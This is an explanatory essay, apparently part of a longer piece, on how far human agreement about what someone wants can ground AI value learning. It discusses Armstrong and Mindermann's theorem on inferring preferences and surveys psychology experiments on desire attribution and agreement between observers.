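# Does agreement about what people want extend to novel and superhuman situations?

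## What does it mean that people agree about what someone wants?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to oneself. Suppose Kate sees a salad and a slice of cake at a canteen counter and takes the salad. Harry and Joan, next in the queue, both conclude that she wanted the salad. Each has made a desire attribution, which is a judgment about what another person or agent wants. Harry and Joan are the observers, and Kate is the target. Interpersonal agreement means that different observers make the same desire attribution about the same target.

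Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would like a machine to do what Harry and Joan did. Value learning means having an AI infer what people want, from behaviour or other evidence, in order to act on it. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but people show much of it in what they do, and others pick it up easily. For this reason, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a 2022 review, discusses theory of mind and preference learning together, covering both the psychology of theory of mind and the algorithms that try to reproduce it. If strangers in a queue reach the same answer about Kate, there seems to be an answer for a machine to learn, and it may hold well beyond the canteen.

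### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

The main obstacle is a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The theorem concerns what an observer could learn about a person's wants from perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and no assumptions about how the person thinks. The paper models the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's foresight, habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy $\pi$, which describes what the person would do in every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

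The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and wants to infer the reward function $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. They proved this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. So everything Kate does is compatible with her wanting anything, given a suitable account of how she chooses, and three such accounts fit her lunch.

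| Reading | Reward for salad | Reward for cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad, chooses well | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Wants cake, always errs | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Wants neither, follows a habit | 0 | 0 | takes the salad whatever the rewards are |

Watching Kate for longer wouldn't show Harry and Joan whether she really wants cake, because $\pi$ already covers what she does on her birthday, the face she makes over the lettuce, and what she would answer if someone asked her. Anyone who holds that Kate wants cake and always errs can add that she also errs when she speaks.

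Armstrong has a better-known example of the same thing. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong grants that a friend would soon know which it was from how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But the friend reaches that conclusion by ignoring the possibility of an agent that wants Bob and still behaves in every circumstance exactly as someone who wants money would. No observation can rule out such an agent, although it isn't recognisably human.

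Misreading what a person wants could lead to high regret, which in this literature is the gap, measured by the person's own reward function, between the best available result and the one the AI brings about. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, by which, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Watching Kate has ruled out no reward function, so that one could still be hers.

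### Simplicity does not close the gap

Scientists usually close gaps like this by preferring the simplest explanation. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and people draw a smooth one. The more surprising result in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this method fails here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Each reading in the table is very simple by this measure, because it amounts to the policy plus a few symbols.

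A realistic account of Kate might say that she likes cake, cares more about her health, and gives way when tired. If we reverse every number in her reward function and have the planner reverse them back before using them, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is only a couple of minus signs longer. Simplicity can therefore do little to separate what Kate wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that this would hardly matter for two theories of gravity that agreed in every prediction, since we could calculate with either. But an AI trying to bring Kate the lunch she wants has to choose between the two accounts.

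Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a sensible account of a person is longer than the crude ones, because it has to separate wants from biases and give the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The crude accounts need none of that detail. Armstrong and Mindermann had weaker support for this claim, which they called a conjecture and defended mostly with informal arguments.

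Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture in a reply on the same forum. He pointed out that a sensible account may be very long and still be the shortest way of generating the behaviour, because the behaviour itself is complicated. If so, a search for the shortest program would find the sensible account before the crude readings, which are built from the behaviour. He added that the same style of argument would discredit simplicity in physics, where one can also construct absurd combinations of laws and starting conditions that fit every event. Armstrong answered that a sensible account yields facts about bias that the policy does not, and that nobody has found a short way to derive those facts from a policy. Kokotajlo's reply weakens the conjecture but does not affect the theorem, and he himself suspected that simplicity would turn out to be insufficient.

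Researchers still faced the same gap in 2026. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it always fits their behaviour perfectly, but doesn't explain it. When circumstances change, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. Without further assumptions, an observer can work out that person's favourite action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. Harry could learn that Kate likes salad best, but not whether she prefers soup to cake.

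*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the sharpest argument that a large quantity of data need not reveal what someone wants. If two worlds generate exactly the same observations but the person prefers different actions in each, any method that relies on those observations behaves identically in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it fails half the time or more. More data of the same kind does not help, but reliable statements from the person would, as would experiments or a justified narrowing of the possible worlds. However, treating Kate's word as reliable already assumes something about how her words relate to her wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her words along with everything else she does. They call such an assumption normative, meaning that it concerns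 how wants relate to behaviour and that observation alone cannot establish it.

### People do it anyway

Despite all this, Harry and Joan needed only about a second in the canteen. Experiments support the impression that people can work backwards from a choice to a want. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants saw choices that other people had made and judged what those people liked. A model that works backwards in this way predicted their judgments well. The participants also did not expect the choosers to be perfect at getting what they wanted. So observers already assume a model of how people plan, and that model allows for mistakes. The general method is called inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible.

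Armstrong found his own theorem counter-intuitive at first and wrote out the case against it himself. An observer can estimate what someone wants from behaviour. The person often confirms the estimate, and it helps to predict what the person does next. That looks like the very step from behaviour to wants that the theorem forbids. His answer, from 2019, is that people share the missing assumption because they share the machinery that supplies it. In symbols:

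$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

Here $K$ is the target, Kate, and $H$ and $J$ are the two observers, Harry and Joan. $h_K$ is the history of Kate's behaviour in typical circumstances, as an outsider sees it. $E$ is what Armstrong calls an empathy module, the part of a mind that takes in someone's history and returns an estimate of what that person wants. $E_H$ is Harry's module and $E_J$ is Joan's. In the last term, Kate applies her own module to herself, and the mark over the $h$ means that she uses her inner history, which includes deliberations that nobody else can see. Harry's estimate is close to Joan's, and both are close to Kate's own.

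Armstrong expects the three to be close because evolution built roughly the same module into everyone, and people interpret others with much the same equipment that they use on themselves. In *Humans interpreting humans* (2019) he lists judgments that nearly everyone accepts, usually including the person being judged. For example, someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He then explicitly makes the normative assumption that one human's model of another's wants and rationality is informative about what that other human wants and how rational they are. He thinks that the part of the mind that forecasts behaviour evolved together with the empathy module and takes its output as input. Harry's good forecasts about Kate therefore show that the two parts suit each other, but they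 are not independent proof that he has found her wants.

If this is right, value learning is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", as Armstrong puts it in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Engineers could extract the assumptions that people already use and build them into the AI, instead of deriving the right ones from first principles. A commenter on that post objected that this only moves the difficulty, because people's assumptions are as hard to identify from outside as their wants are. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier, but he didn't regard either task as hopeless.

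The evolutionary explanation is a plausible guess, but Armstrong offered no experiment to support it. He claimed only that people agree much more than they would by chance, which is a weak claim. Finding out how closely they agree would require measurement.

He also warned that the modules work well only in typical situations. Empathy and prediction both begin to fail if people can modify themselves at will, or if strange beings such as AIs or human-AI mergers appear. His idea of "typical" is broad. He considers the universe of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are mostly modern humans with something exaggerated, and he considers both very ordinary compared with the minds that could exist. He added that the modules differ somewhat between people and between cultures even in familiar settings. For example, Americans tend to explain an action by the person's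 character, while Indians give more weight to circumstances.

Armstrong imagined programmers building a clickbait detector. They collect examples of articles that people click on but would not really want to read, train a network on them, and adjust it until the results look right. At each step they consult their own empathy modules. The detector inherits their judgment for ordinary articles, but Armstrong expected it to do badly on new kinds. When a reader asked how he knew, he offered the analogy of chess masters, who did not find it easy to write chess programs and whose programs did not carry over to other games. He agreed that a real experiment would be good. His warning is an argument about how such systems probably behave, and it needs evidence as much as the optimism does.

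### Facts or interpretations?

A LessWrong user called Veedrac raised a different objection. Veedrac pointed out that the mirror-image argument is about mathematical functions, while people are physical things. Armstrong had not shown that a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome is at least as complex as one who pursues a bad outcome but reliably produces a good one by mistake.

In his reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong wrote that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. He was building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett uses the stance for prediction, whereas Armstrong wants one that identifies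 preferences so that an AI can satisfy them. His theorem implies that a stance can be excellent for prediction but useless for identifying preferences. People do not notice that they are choosing an interpretation because they all take the same stance by instinct. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of thunder for a similar reason, though to a mind without human empathy it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong even wrote that a superintelligent AI that could predict people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

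Veedrac replied by comparing preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scheme is much simpler, but nobody infers that heat is a matter of interpretation, because only the scale is arbitrary. Veedrac argued that the arbitrary choices in a reward function are likewise part of the model and don't change what the person actually likes. Anyone who denied that Veedrac preferred a happy life to a life of pure agony would, on this view, be factually wrong. Armstrong maintained that a generic outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in people. He said it is enough that people have preferences "in a subjective sense", which their own empathy and self-reflection can partly define.

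The agony example is hard to dismiss, and Armstrong did not really try to answer it. But agony is about as clear as a want can be, so the example gives little help with a person who is torn between two jobs. The two positions are also closer in practice than they sound. Armstrong's paper on Alice allows that looking inside her head might reveal whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face, provided that the observer knows what the parts inside her head stand for. The dispute matters in situations that the shared machinery did not evolve to handle. If Veedrac is right, a person in such a situation may have a definite want that every observer misses. Armstrong's view implies that there may be no fact about what the person wants once observers' modules return different answers and the person's own module returns none.

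### Three questions, and where they get hard

People conflate several claims when they say that everyone can tell what Kate wants. One is that Harry and Joan agree with each other. This is interpersonal agreement, and it corresponds to the left-hand $\approx$ in Armstrong's formula. Another is that they agree with Kate. This is accuracy, a match between an observer's answer and the target's own report, choice or later endorsement, and it corresponds to the right-hand $\approx$. Observers can agree and all be wrong. Kate may have longed for the cake and left it because of a nut allergy, in which case Harry and Joan are both mistaken. They might even be mistaken for the same reason, if both like salad and attribute their own wants to her, which is called projection.

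The formula does not cover whether Kate has a settled want for anyone to agree about. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how a want can be unsettled without the person being confused. Some options are not comparable for her: she ranks neither above the other, and does not regard them as equal. If she has to choose, she may take one today and the other tomorrow. An observer who assumes that she has a complete ranking will mistake this inconsistency for error. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats preferences in general as products of experience and social life, which people keep revising as they interpret themselves. Psychologists call a preference constructed when someone forms it while answering a question, so that it depends on how the question was put.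 Even if Kate has no settled want in the moment, she might have idealised wants, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and had time to reflect, but those may or may not be settled.

The three questions can have different answers when there is no behaviour to observe, though in a canteen they tend to get the same one. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about much more than they can ever show through action, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He proposes value-to-value inference, which means working out an unknown want from known wants and beliefs, without observing behaviour towards the new thing. For example, if Kate avoids cake for her health, she probably wants clean air as well.

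The inference must extend furthest in "far cases", situations very different from ordinary life. A case can be far because the option is new, as when someone offers Kate a change to her brain that would make lettuce taste better than cake ever did. It can be far because the trade-off is unprecedented, as when she must weigh the taste of every meal she will ever eat against an extra thousand years of life. Or it can be far because the agent is much more capable than any human, and Harry and Joan are trying to tell what it wants by watching what it does at the counter.

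Harry and Joan will seldom meet such cases by accident. A powerful AI might produce many of them because, as one of Armstrong's commenters noted, a system that searches over many more actions than a person would consider will more often create situations where human judgments behave oddly. Worst-case value learning must work in every situation the AI could bring about, not only in typical ones. A system fails that standard if it correctly infers what Kate wants at every lunch of her life but gets it wrong once, when someone offers to change her brain.

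## How closely do people agree about wants in everyday life?

Psychologists have tried to measure how closely people agree about what someone else wants, usually by showing several observers the same behaviour and asking each what the person wanted. Their results give a baseline for agreement in novel and superhuman situations. If Harry and Joan often disagree about what Kate wants for lunch, then a disagreement about whether she would want her brain changed may have little to do with how strange the change is.

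### Reading a goal from a path

The simplest experiments show people only movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the observers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals marked A, B and C. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the observers rated how likely each goal was.

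In many of the mazes, a wall stood between the dot and the two goals, A in the top right corner and B in the bottom right. If the wall was solid, the dot had to go over the top to reach either goal, so observers could not tell from the detour which one it was heading for. If the wall had a gap, a dot heading for B could have taken a shortcut through it. When a dot went over the top instead of through the gap, observers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest steps were equally consistent with both goals.

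Baker and colleagues modelled this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path, maze}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \text{goal, maze}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{maze})$$

The last factor is how likely the goal seemed before the dot moved. The factor before it is the chance that someone with that goal would take that path, assuming that agents usually choose efficient routes but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose four in five travellers bound for A would go over the top, but only one in five bound for B would. If A and B seemed equally likely at the start, A is four times as likely as B to be the goal of a dot that goes over the top. The assumption about efficient routes is the normative assumption that is needed according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

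The best version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal now and then. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observers' average ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A version with a fixed goal scored 0.82. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest movement scored 0.96, because most of the animations were easy and nearly any sensible method gave the same answer.

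*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used a situation closer to Kate's. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He walks past a Korean truck and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios and rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each cuisine. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for his desires and 0.78 for his initial beliefs.

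The walk matters because it takes effort. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people from a young age assume others intuitively maximise utility, weighing the rewards they expect against the costs. Someone who takes a nearby apple instead of a banana across the room may still prefer bananas, but not by enough to cross the room. When the food-truck researchers removed the cost of walking from their model, its correlation with the desire ratings fell to 0.75.

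Observers can also recognise a goal that the target fails to reach. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a puzzle in which a character collects keys to reach one of three gems. In one animation, the character wasted a key on the first door and so could never open the second. On average, observers identified the gem the character wanted as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the character would never get it. In another task, the character stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer", and observers correctly inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". These mistakes are small and familiar, unlike those of the planner in the theorem, which errs every time.

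All these experiments made agreement easier than it would be in a canteen. The observers knew there was a goal and had a short list of candidates. The behaviour also made sense. The food-truck researchers excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational agent would have acted that way. Infants seem to need sensible behaviour too. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which babies formed no expectations about what an agent would do next if they had seen it take pointless detours from the start.

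### The averaging trap

The correlation of 0.97 compares a model with the average of 16 observers, so it doesn't measure how closely individual people agree with one another. Because averaging cancels out individual quirks, the average of a large group can be very stable even when its members agree only loosely.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how stable. If any two observers' ratings correlate at $r$ on average, the average of $k$ observers has a reliability of

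$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Reliability here is the correlation we should expect between this group's average and that of another group of the same size. For 30 observers who correlate with one another at only 0.3,

$$r_{30} = \frac{30 \times 0.3}{1 + 29 \times 0.3} = \frac{9}{9.7} \approx 0.93$$

If people rate how much Kate wants each of two things, and their ratings follow a bell curve, two individuals whose ratings correlate at 0.3 will agree on which she wants more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two panels of 30 such people, each answering with its average, will agree about 88% of the time. A model trained on one panel's answers would therefore appear very accurate when tested against the other's, even though two individuals would still disagree on about 40% of the questions.

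We can also run the formula backwards. A model cannot be expected to correlate with an average more closely than the square root of that average's reliability. So a published correlation $\rho$ with the average of $k$ observers implies a rough minimum for the agreement between individuals:

$$r_{\min} = \frac{\rho^2}{k - (k-1)\rho^2}$$

| What observers judged | Observers averaged | Model's correlation with the average | Minimum correlation between two observers |
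|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of a dot in a maze | 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Which gem a character wants | 18 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Which food a student wants | 16 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| What the student believed | 16 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Where hidden food carts stood | 176 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The last row comes from a second experiment in the food-truck paper, in which observers knew the target's tastes and inferred from his route where three carts were. Its correlation of 0.91 matches the one for the student's desires, but because it averages the judgments of 176 people, it guarantees almost no agreement between any two of them. These guaranteed levels are minimums, and the real agreement could be far higher. The maze experiment shows at least moderate agreement between individuals, while the other correlations are compatible with a good deal of disagreement.

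Rules for excluding participants can raise agreement further. Alanqary and colleagues excluded two of 20 people from the gem task and five of 32 from the spelling task for failing comprehension questions or scoring too few points. Points depended on the probability a person gave to the true goal. Excluding low scorers is a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it also removes attentive people who inferred a different goal. Scores in the gem task still varied widely, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 10.

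### Broccoli and crackers

Adults in these experiments could rely on a lifetime of watching other people. Studies of toddlers show when children begin to recognise that other people's wants differ from their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child had a bowl of goldfish-shaped crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. She held her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

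The experimenter showed half the children that she liked the crackers, so they could be right by offering their own favourite. She showed the other half that she liked the broccoli. Of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything, 73% gave her the food she had liked, and they did nearly as well when her taste differed from theirs (69%) as when it matched (76%). The 14-month-olds mostly offered crackers whatever she had shown. When she liked broccoli, 87% of those who responded gave her crackers, so they seem to have projected their own taste onto her.

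This famous result is based on small numbers. More than two-thirds of the 14-month-olds gave her nothing, and the 87% comes from about eight children. Among the 18-month-olds, the success with broccoli came mainly from the older half, who erred 8% of the time. The younger half erred 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

A later study, *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015), reproduced the younger children's failure. In the harder version of the task, only 15 of 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months offered the food that the experimenter liked. The researchers then trained 40 infants who had failed. Half watched two adults who liked different toys, and half watched two adults who liked the same ones. Immediately afterwards, seven of the 20 infants in each group gave the right food. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen adults with different tastes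 did so, compared with seven of 20 in the other group. The study did not test 18-month-olds, so it does not confirm that they succeed.

Other evidence seems to conflict with the idea that young infants think everyone likes the same things. Gandhi and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of nine and 13 months looked longer, as if surprised, when a person reached for a toy she had previously passed over, but not when a different person reached for it. This suggests they had attributed the preference to one person, months before children in the broccoli task stop offering their own favourite. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) also say that the evidence on how toddlers understand preference and desire is conflicting. Some of the conflict may arise because looking longer is much less demanding than handing over food.

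The most useful figures on agreement between individuals are in the methods sections of these studies. To establish which food each child liked, Repacholi and Gopnik had a coder watch silent video of the child eating, playing with the food or throwing it on the floor. A second coder independently judged about a third of the recordings, and the two chose the same one of six categories 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the age group and the stage of the session. Doan and colleagues reported 91% for the same judgment. These percentages compare one person with another, so the averaging trap does not affect them. However, they come from trained coders applying fixed categories to toddlers, who hide very little.

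### Observers from different cultures

Most of the observers so far were Americans, many of them connected with one university. *Accurate Judgments of Intention from Motion Cues Alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) compared adults in Germany with Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Volunteers had steered two figures around a computer screen with an assigned aim, such as chasing, fighting or courting. Observers in both groups saw only the movements, and they identified the aim at rates well above chance. Because the researchers had assigned the aims, the experiment tested accuracy as well as agreement. The results are good evidence that people with very different lives read some broad goals in the same way.

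Cultures differ more when people explain why someone had a goal. In *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984), Joan Miller asked Americans and Hindu Indians to explain good and bad things done by people they knew. American adults mentioned the person's character about twice as often as Indian adults. Young children in the two countries differed little, so the difference between adults seems to be learned.

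One Indian participant described a lawyer whose motorcycle passenger fell off and was badly hurt. The lawyer left the passenger at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger died. The participant explained that the lawyer had a duty to his client. An American given the same story called the lawyer irresponsible and aggressive in pursuing his career. Both would presumably have agreed that he wanted to get to court, but they disagreed about why. An AI trying to help the lawyer would need to know whether he cared about his client or his career.

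Observers within one culture also differ. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* describes an experiment with two animated triangles whose movements suggested thoughts and feelings. Autistic participants described the triangles in these terms less often and less accurately than other participants did. The agreement in the maze experiments may therefore hold mainly among observers whose minds work in similar ways.

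### Agreement with the target

To measure how accurately people guess each other's thoughts, researchers need each person's own account of them. In research described in *Everyday Mind Reading* (2003), the psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people in conversation. Each person then watched the recording, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote down what it was. The partner watched the recording with the same stops and guessed what the other had been thinking. Raters gave each guess two points if it matched in substance, one if it was close and none if it was wrong.

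Strangers typically earned about a fifth of the available points, and close friends and married couples about a third. These results are much weaker than those of the maze experiments, but the task is far harder. An observer who picks at random from three goals is right a third of the time, while someone who guesses at random what a stranger is thinking will almost never be right. Many of the thoughts were also not wants. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the agreement in the laboratory comes from giving observers a short list of answers, which people don't have in everyday life.

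People often try to understand others better by imagining themselves in their position. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this works in 25 experiments. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict which activities and products their spouses would like. Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected that taking the other person's perspective would help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy and overall seemed to reduce it slightly. It made participants rely less on their own views, but the judgments they made instead were no more accurate. In a final experiment, talking to the other person about the questions did improve accuracy.

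So projection is only part of the problem. Even if Harry stops assuming that Kate shares his love of salad, he may have no better idea of what she likes. He would do better to ask her, which the family of an unconscious patient cannot do.

### What a user wants from an AI

Developers of AI systems depend on this kind of judgment when they pay people to compare a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor read a user's request, worked out what the user wanted, and ranked several answers. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time about which of two answers was better. OpenAI had screened those contractors partly for how well their rankings matched its researchers' own, but others who had not been screened agreed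 77% of the time.

By the method used above for Kate, agreement of 73% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.65 between two people. That is well above the minimums in the table, but two careful readers of the same request still disagree on more than one comparison in four. The figure also combines two judgments, since contractors might agree about what a user wanted but disagree about which answer provided it. And it measures agreement only among the contractors, while the user who typed the request might have agreed with either of them or with neither.

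### Direction and strength

How closely people agree depends fairly clearly on the kind of want. Observers nearly all agree about broad goals, such as which of a few visible things someone is heading for, and about obvious likes and dislikes. Emotional reactions are especially revealing. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether a character had wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and observers could tell what the character wanted in every condition.

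In the broccoli experiment, observers agreed on whether the experimenter seemed to like or dislike a food, but not on how strongly. To check her acting, Repacholi and Gopnik asked adults who did not know the study's design to watch her face on silent video. These coders agreed every time on whether her expression was positive or negative and on which emotion it showed. They also rated its intensity from one to five, but those ratings were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

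The same thing happens with money. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing payoffs with a stranger, while others predicted the choices. A simplified version of their formula for how much a chooser values a division is

$$U = a\,x + b\,y - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0)$$

Here $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ is the stranger's. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much the chooser cares about each payoff, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure her dislike of being behind and of being ahead. Suppose someone chooses three each over four for herself and one for the stranger. She may simply care about the stranger, in which case $b$ must be more than half of $a$. Or she may care nothing for the stranger's payoff but dislike being ahead, in which case $\beta$ must be more than a third of $a$. Her choice fits either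 motive, so observers have to see how she chooses between other divisions to tell the motives apart.

Before seeing any choices, the predictors expected self-interest to dominate. They were right, as most choosers gave their own payoff about nine times the weight of the stranger's. But the predictors also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, as economists had usually assumed. The choosers on the whole minded being ahead more. So observers can be right about what people broadly want and still share a mistaken view of which of two wants is stronger.

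Tastes and priorities lie between these extremes. Observers can learn someone's tastes from a revealing choice, such as the student walking past the Korean truck, but even married people predict each other's tastes imperfectly. Priorities are harder to infer, because they depend on how strong one want is compared with another. Harry and Joan can both be sure that Kate likes good food and wants to stay healthy, and still disagree about how much pleasure she would give up for another year of life. This seldom matters at lunch, because she would choose the same salad under many different weightings.

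## What produces the agreement, and would it still work in a new situation?

Harry and Joan's agreement about Kate's lunch could have several causes, and some would still produce agreement in less familiar situations than others. Perhaps Harry and Joan have minds like Kate's and use them as models of hers. They may have similar bodies and lives, and so expect the same things. Other people may have corrected their mistakes for so long that few remain. Or they may reason from basic wants that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting to stay healthy. All four causes would lead to the same answer about lunch, but they could lead to different answers if someone offered to change Kate's brain or copy it onto a computer.

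### Using one's own mind as a model

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued over how people work out what others think and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the two main accounts. According to theory-theory, observers rely on general rules that they know without being able to state them, such as the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. According to simulation theory, observers imagine themselves in the other person's position, so they mostly don't need such rules. For example, a chess player can guess her opponent's next move by imagining herself on the other side of the board, deciding what she would do, and attributing that decision to the opponent.

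Some evidence for simulation comes from people with Huntington's disease, who have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces. They still know what disgust is and can recognise it from other visual clues. Most researchers now think that people both simulate and theorise, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

If Harry and Joan simulate, they agree because similar minds give similar answers about the same situation, much as Armstrong's formula suggests. Their agreement could then extend to many new situations. Harry has never been offered a trip to the Moon, but he can imagine the offer and see whether he is tempted. Simulation requires a target whose mind works like his.

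In 1987, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that simulating a person is really theory in disguise. He compared it to pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what you will do when the wind blows, which you can only answer from what you know about physics. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, two defenders of simulation, agreed about bridges but replied that people are alike enough to simulate each other using their own minds in place of a theory. An observer who tried to simulate an agent far more capable than any human would be closer to the person pretending to be a bridge, and two observers would agree only if they held the same theory of such agents.

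Heal also thought that simulation fails for some changes within a single person. Harry can simulate Kate's reasoning, but if she takes a drug, he can't work out its effects by imagining that he has taken it too. He has to know what the drug does. The same would be true of an operation that made lettuce taste better than cake. Harry could simulate Kate deciding whether to have the operation, but he couldn't simulate what she would want afterwards.

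A later exchange matters more for value learning than it did for the original debate. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that anyone who simulates another person must first assume that people are alike, which is already a theory. Defenders of simulation can answer that people only have to be alike, and nobody has to know that they are. If so, Harry may get no warning when the likeness is gone. He would simulate the altered Kate as readily as the old one, and Joan, whose mind still resembles his, would get the same result, so they would keep agreeing with each other even though both were wrong about Kate.

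### Similar bodies and similar lives

Even identical minds need similar information to reach the same answer. Harry and Joan have both eaten salad and cake, and both are hungry by noon, so they hardly need to think about Kate to expect that she will want lunch.

People's own physical state affects these judgments. In *More Than Skin Deep*, participants who were outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered other people, and participants who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others. Both effects disappeared when participants believed the other person held opposing political views. Politics has little to do with thirst, so people seem to stop projecting when someone strikes them as different, even when the difference is irrelevant. The Jury Expert's *polar opposites empathy does not extend across the political aisle* (2012) describes a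 similar result for preferences. College students projected their own views on body piercing and capital punishment onto students at their own university, but not onto students elsewhere.

Projection can work well between people who lead similar lives. Eyal and colleagues discuss a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by simply giving their own, because the spouses were alike.

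A far case could break this arrangement in two ways. Harry and Joan have always had bodies, so they might agree that life as a computer program would be miserable, even though someone living that life might enjoy it. Or they might disagree about whether the program is something they can compare with themselves. If Joan sees it as a person and Harry sees it as a machine, only Joan will project her own wants onto it. The experiments on political opponents make this plausible, although they involved much smaller differences.

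### Correction and mindshaping

In everyday conversation, people get more than one chance to understand each other. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 times when a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Sometimes the listener only said "Huh?", and sometimes they offered a guess, such as "She had a boy?", for the speaker to confirm or correct. These exchanges were about what people said, which isn't always what they want, but they suggest that everyday understanding depends a lot on being able to check.

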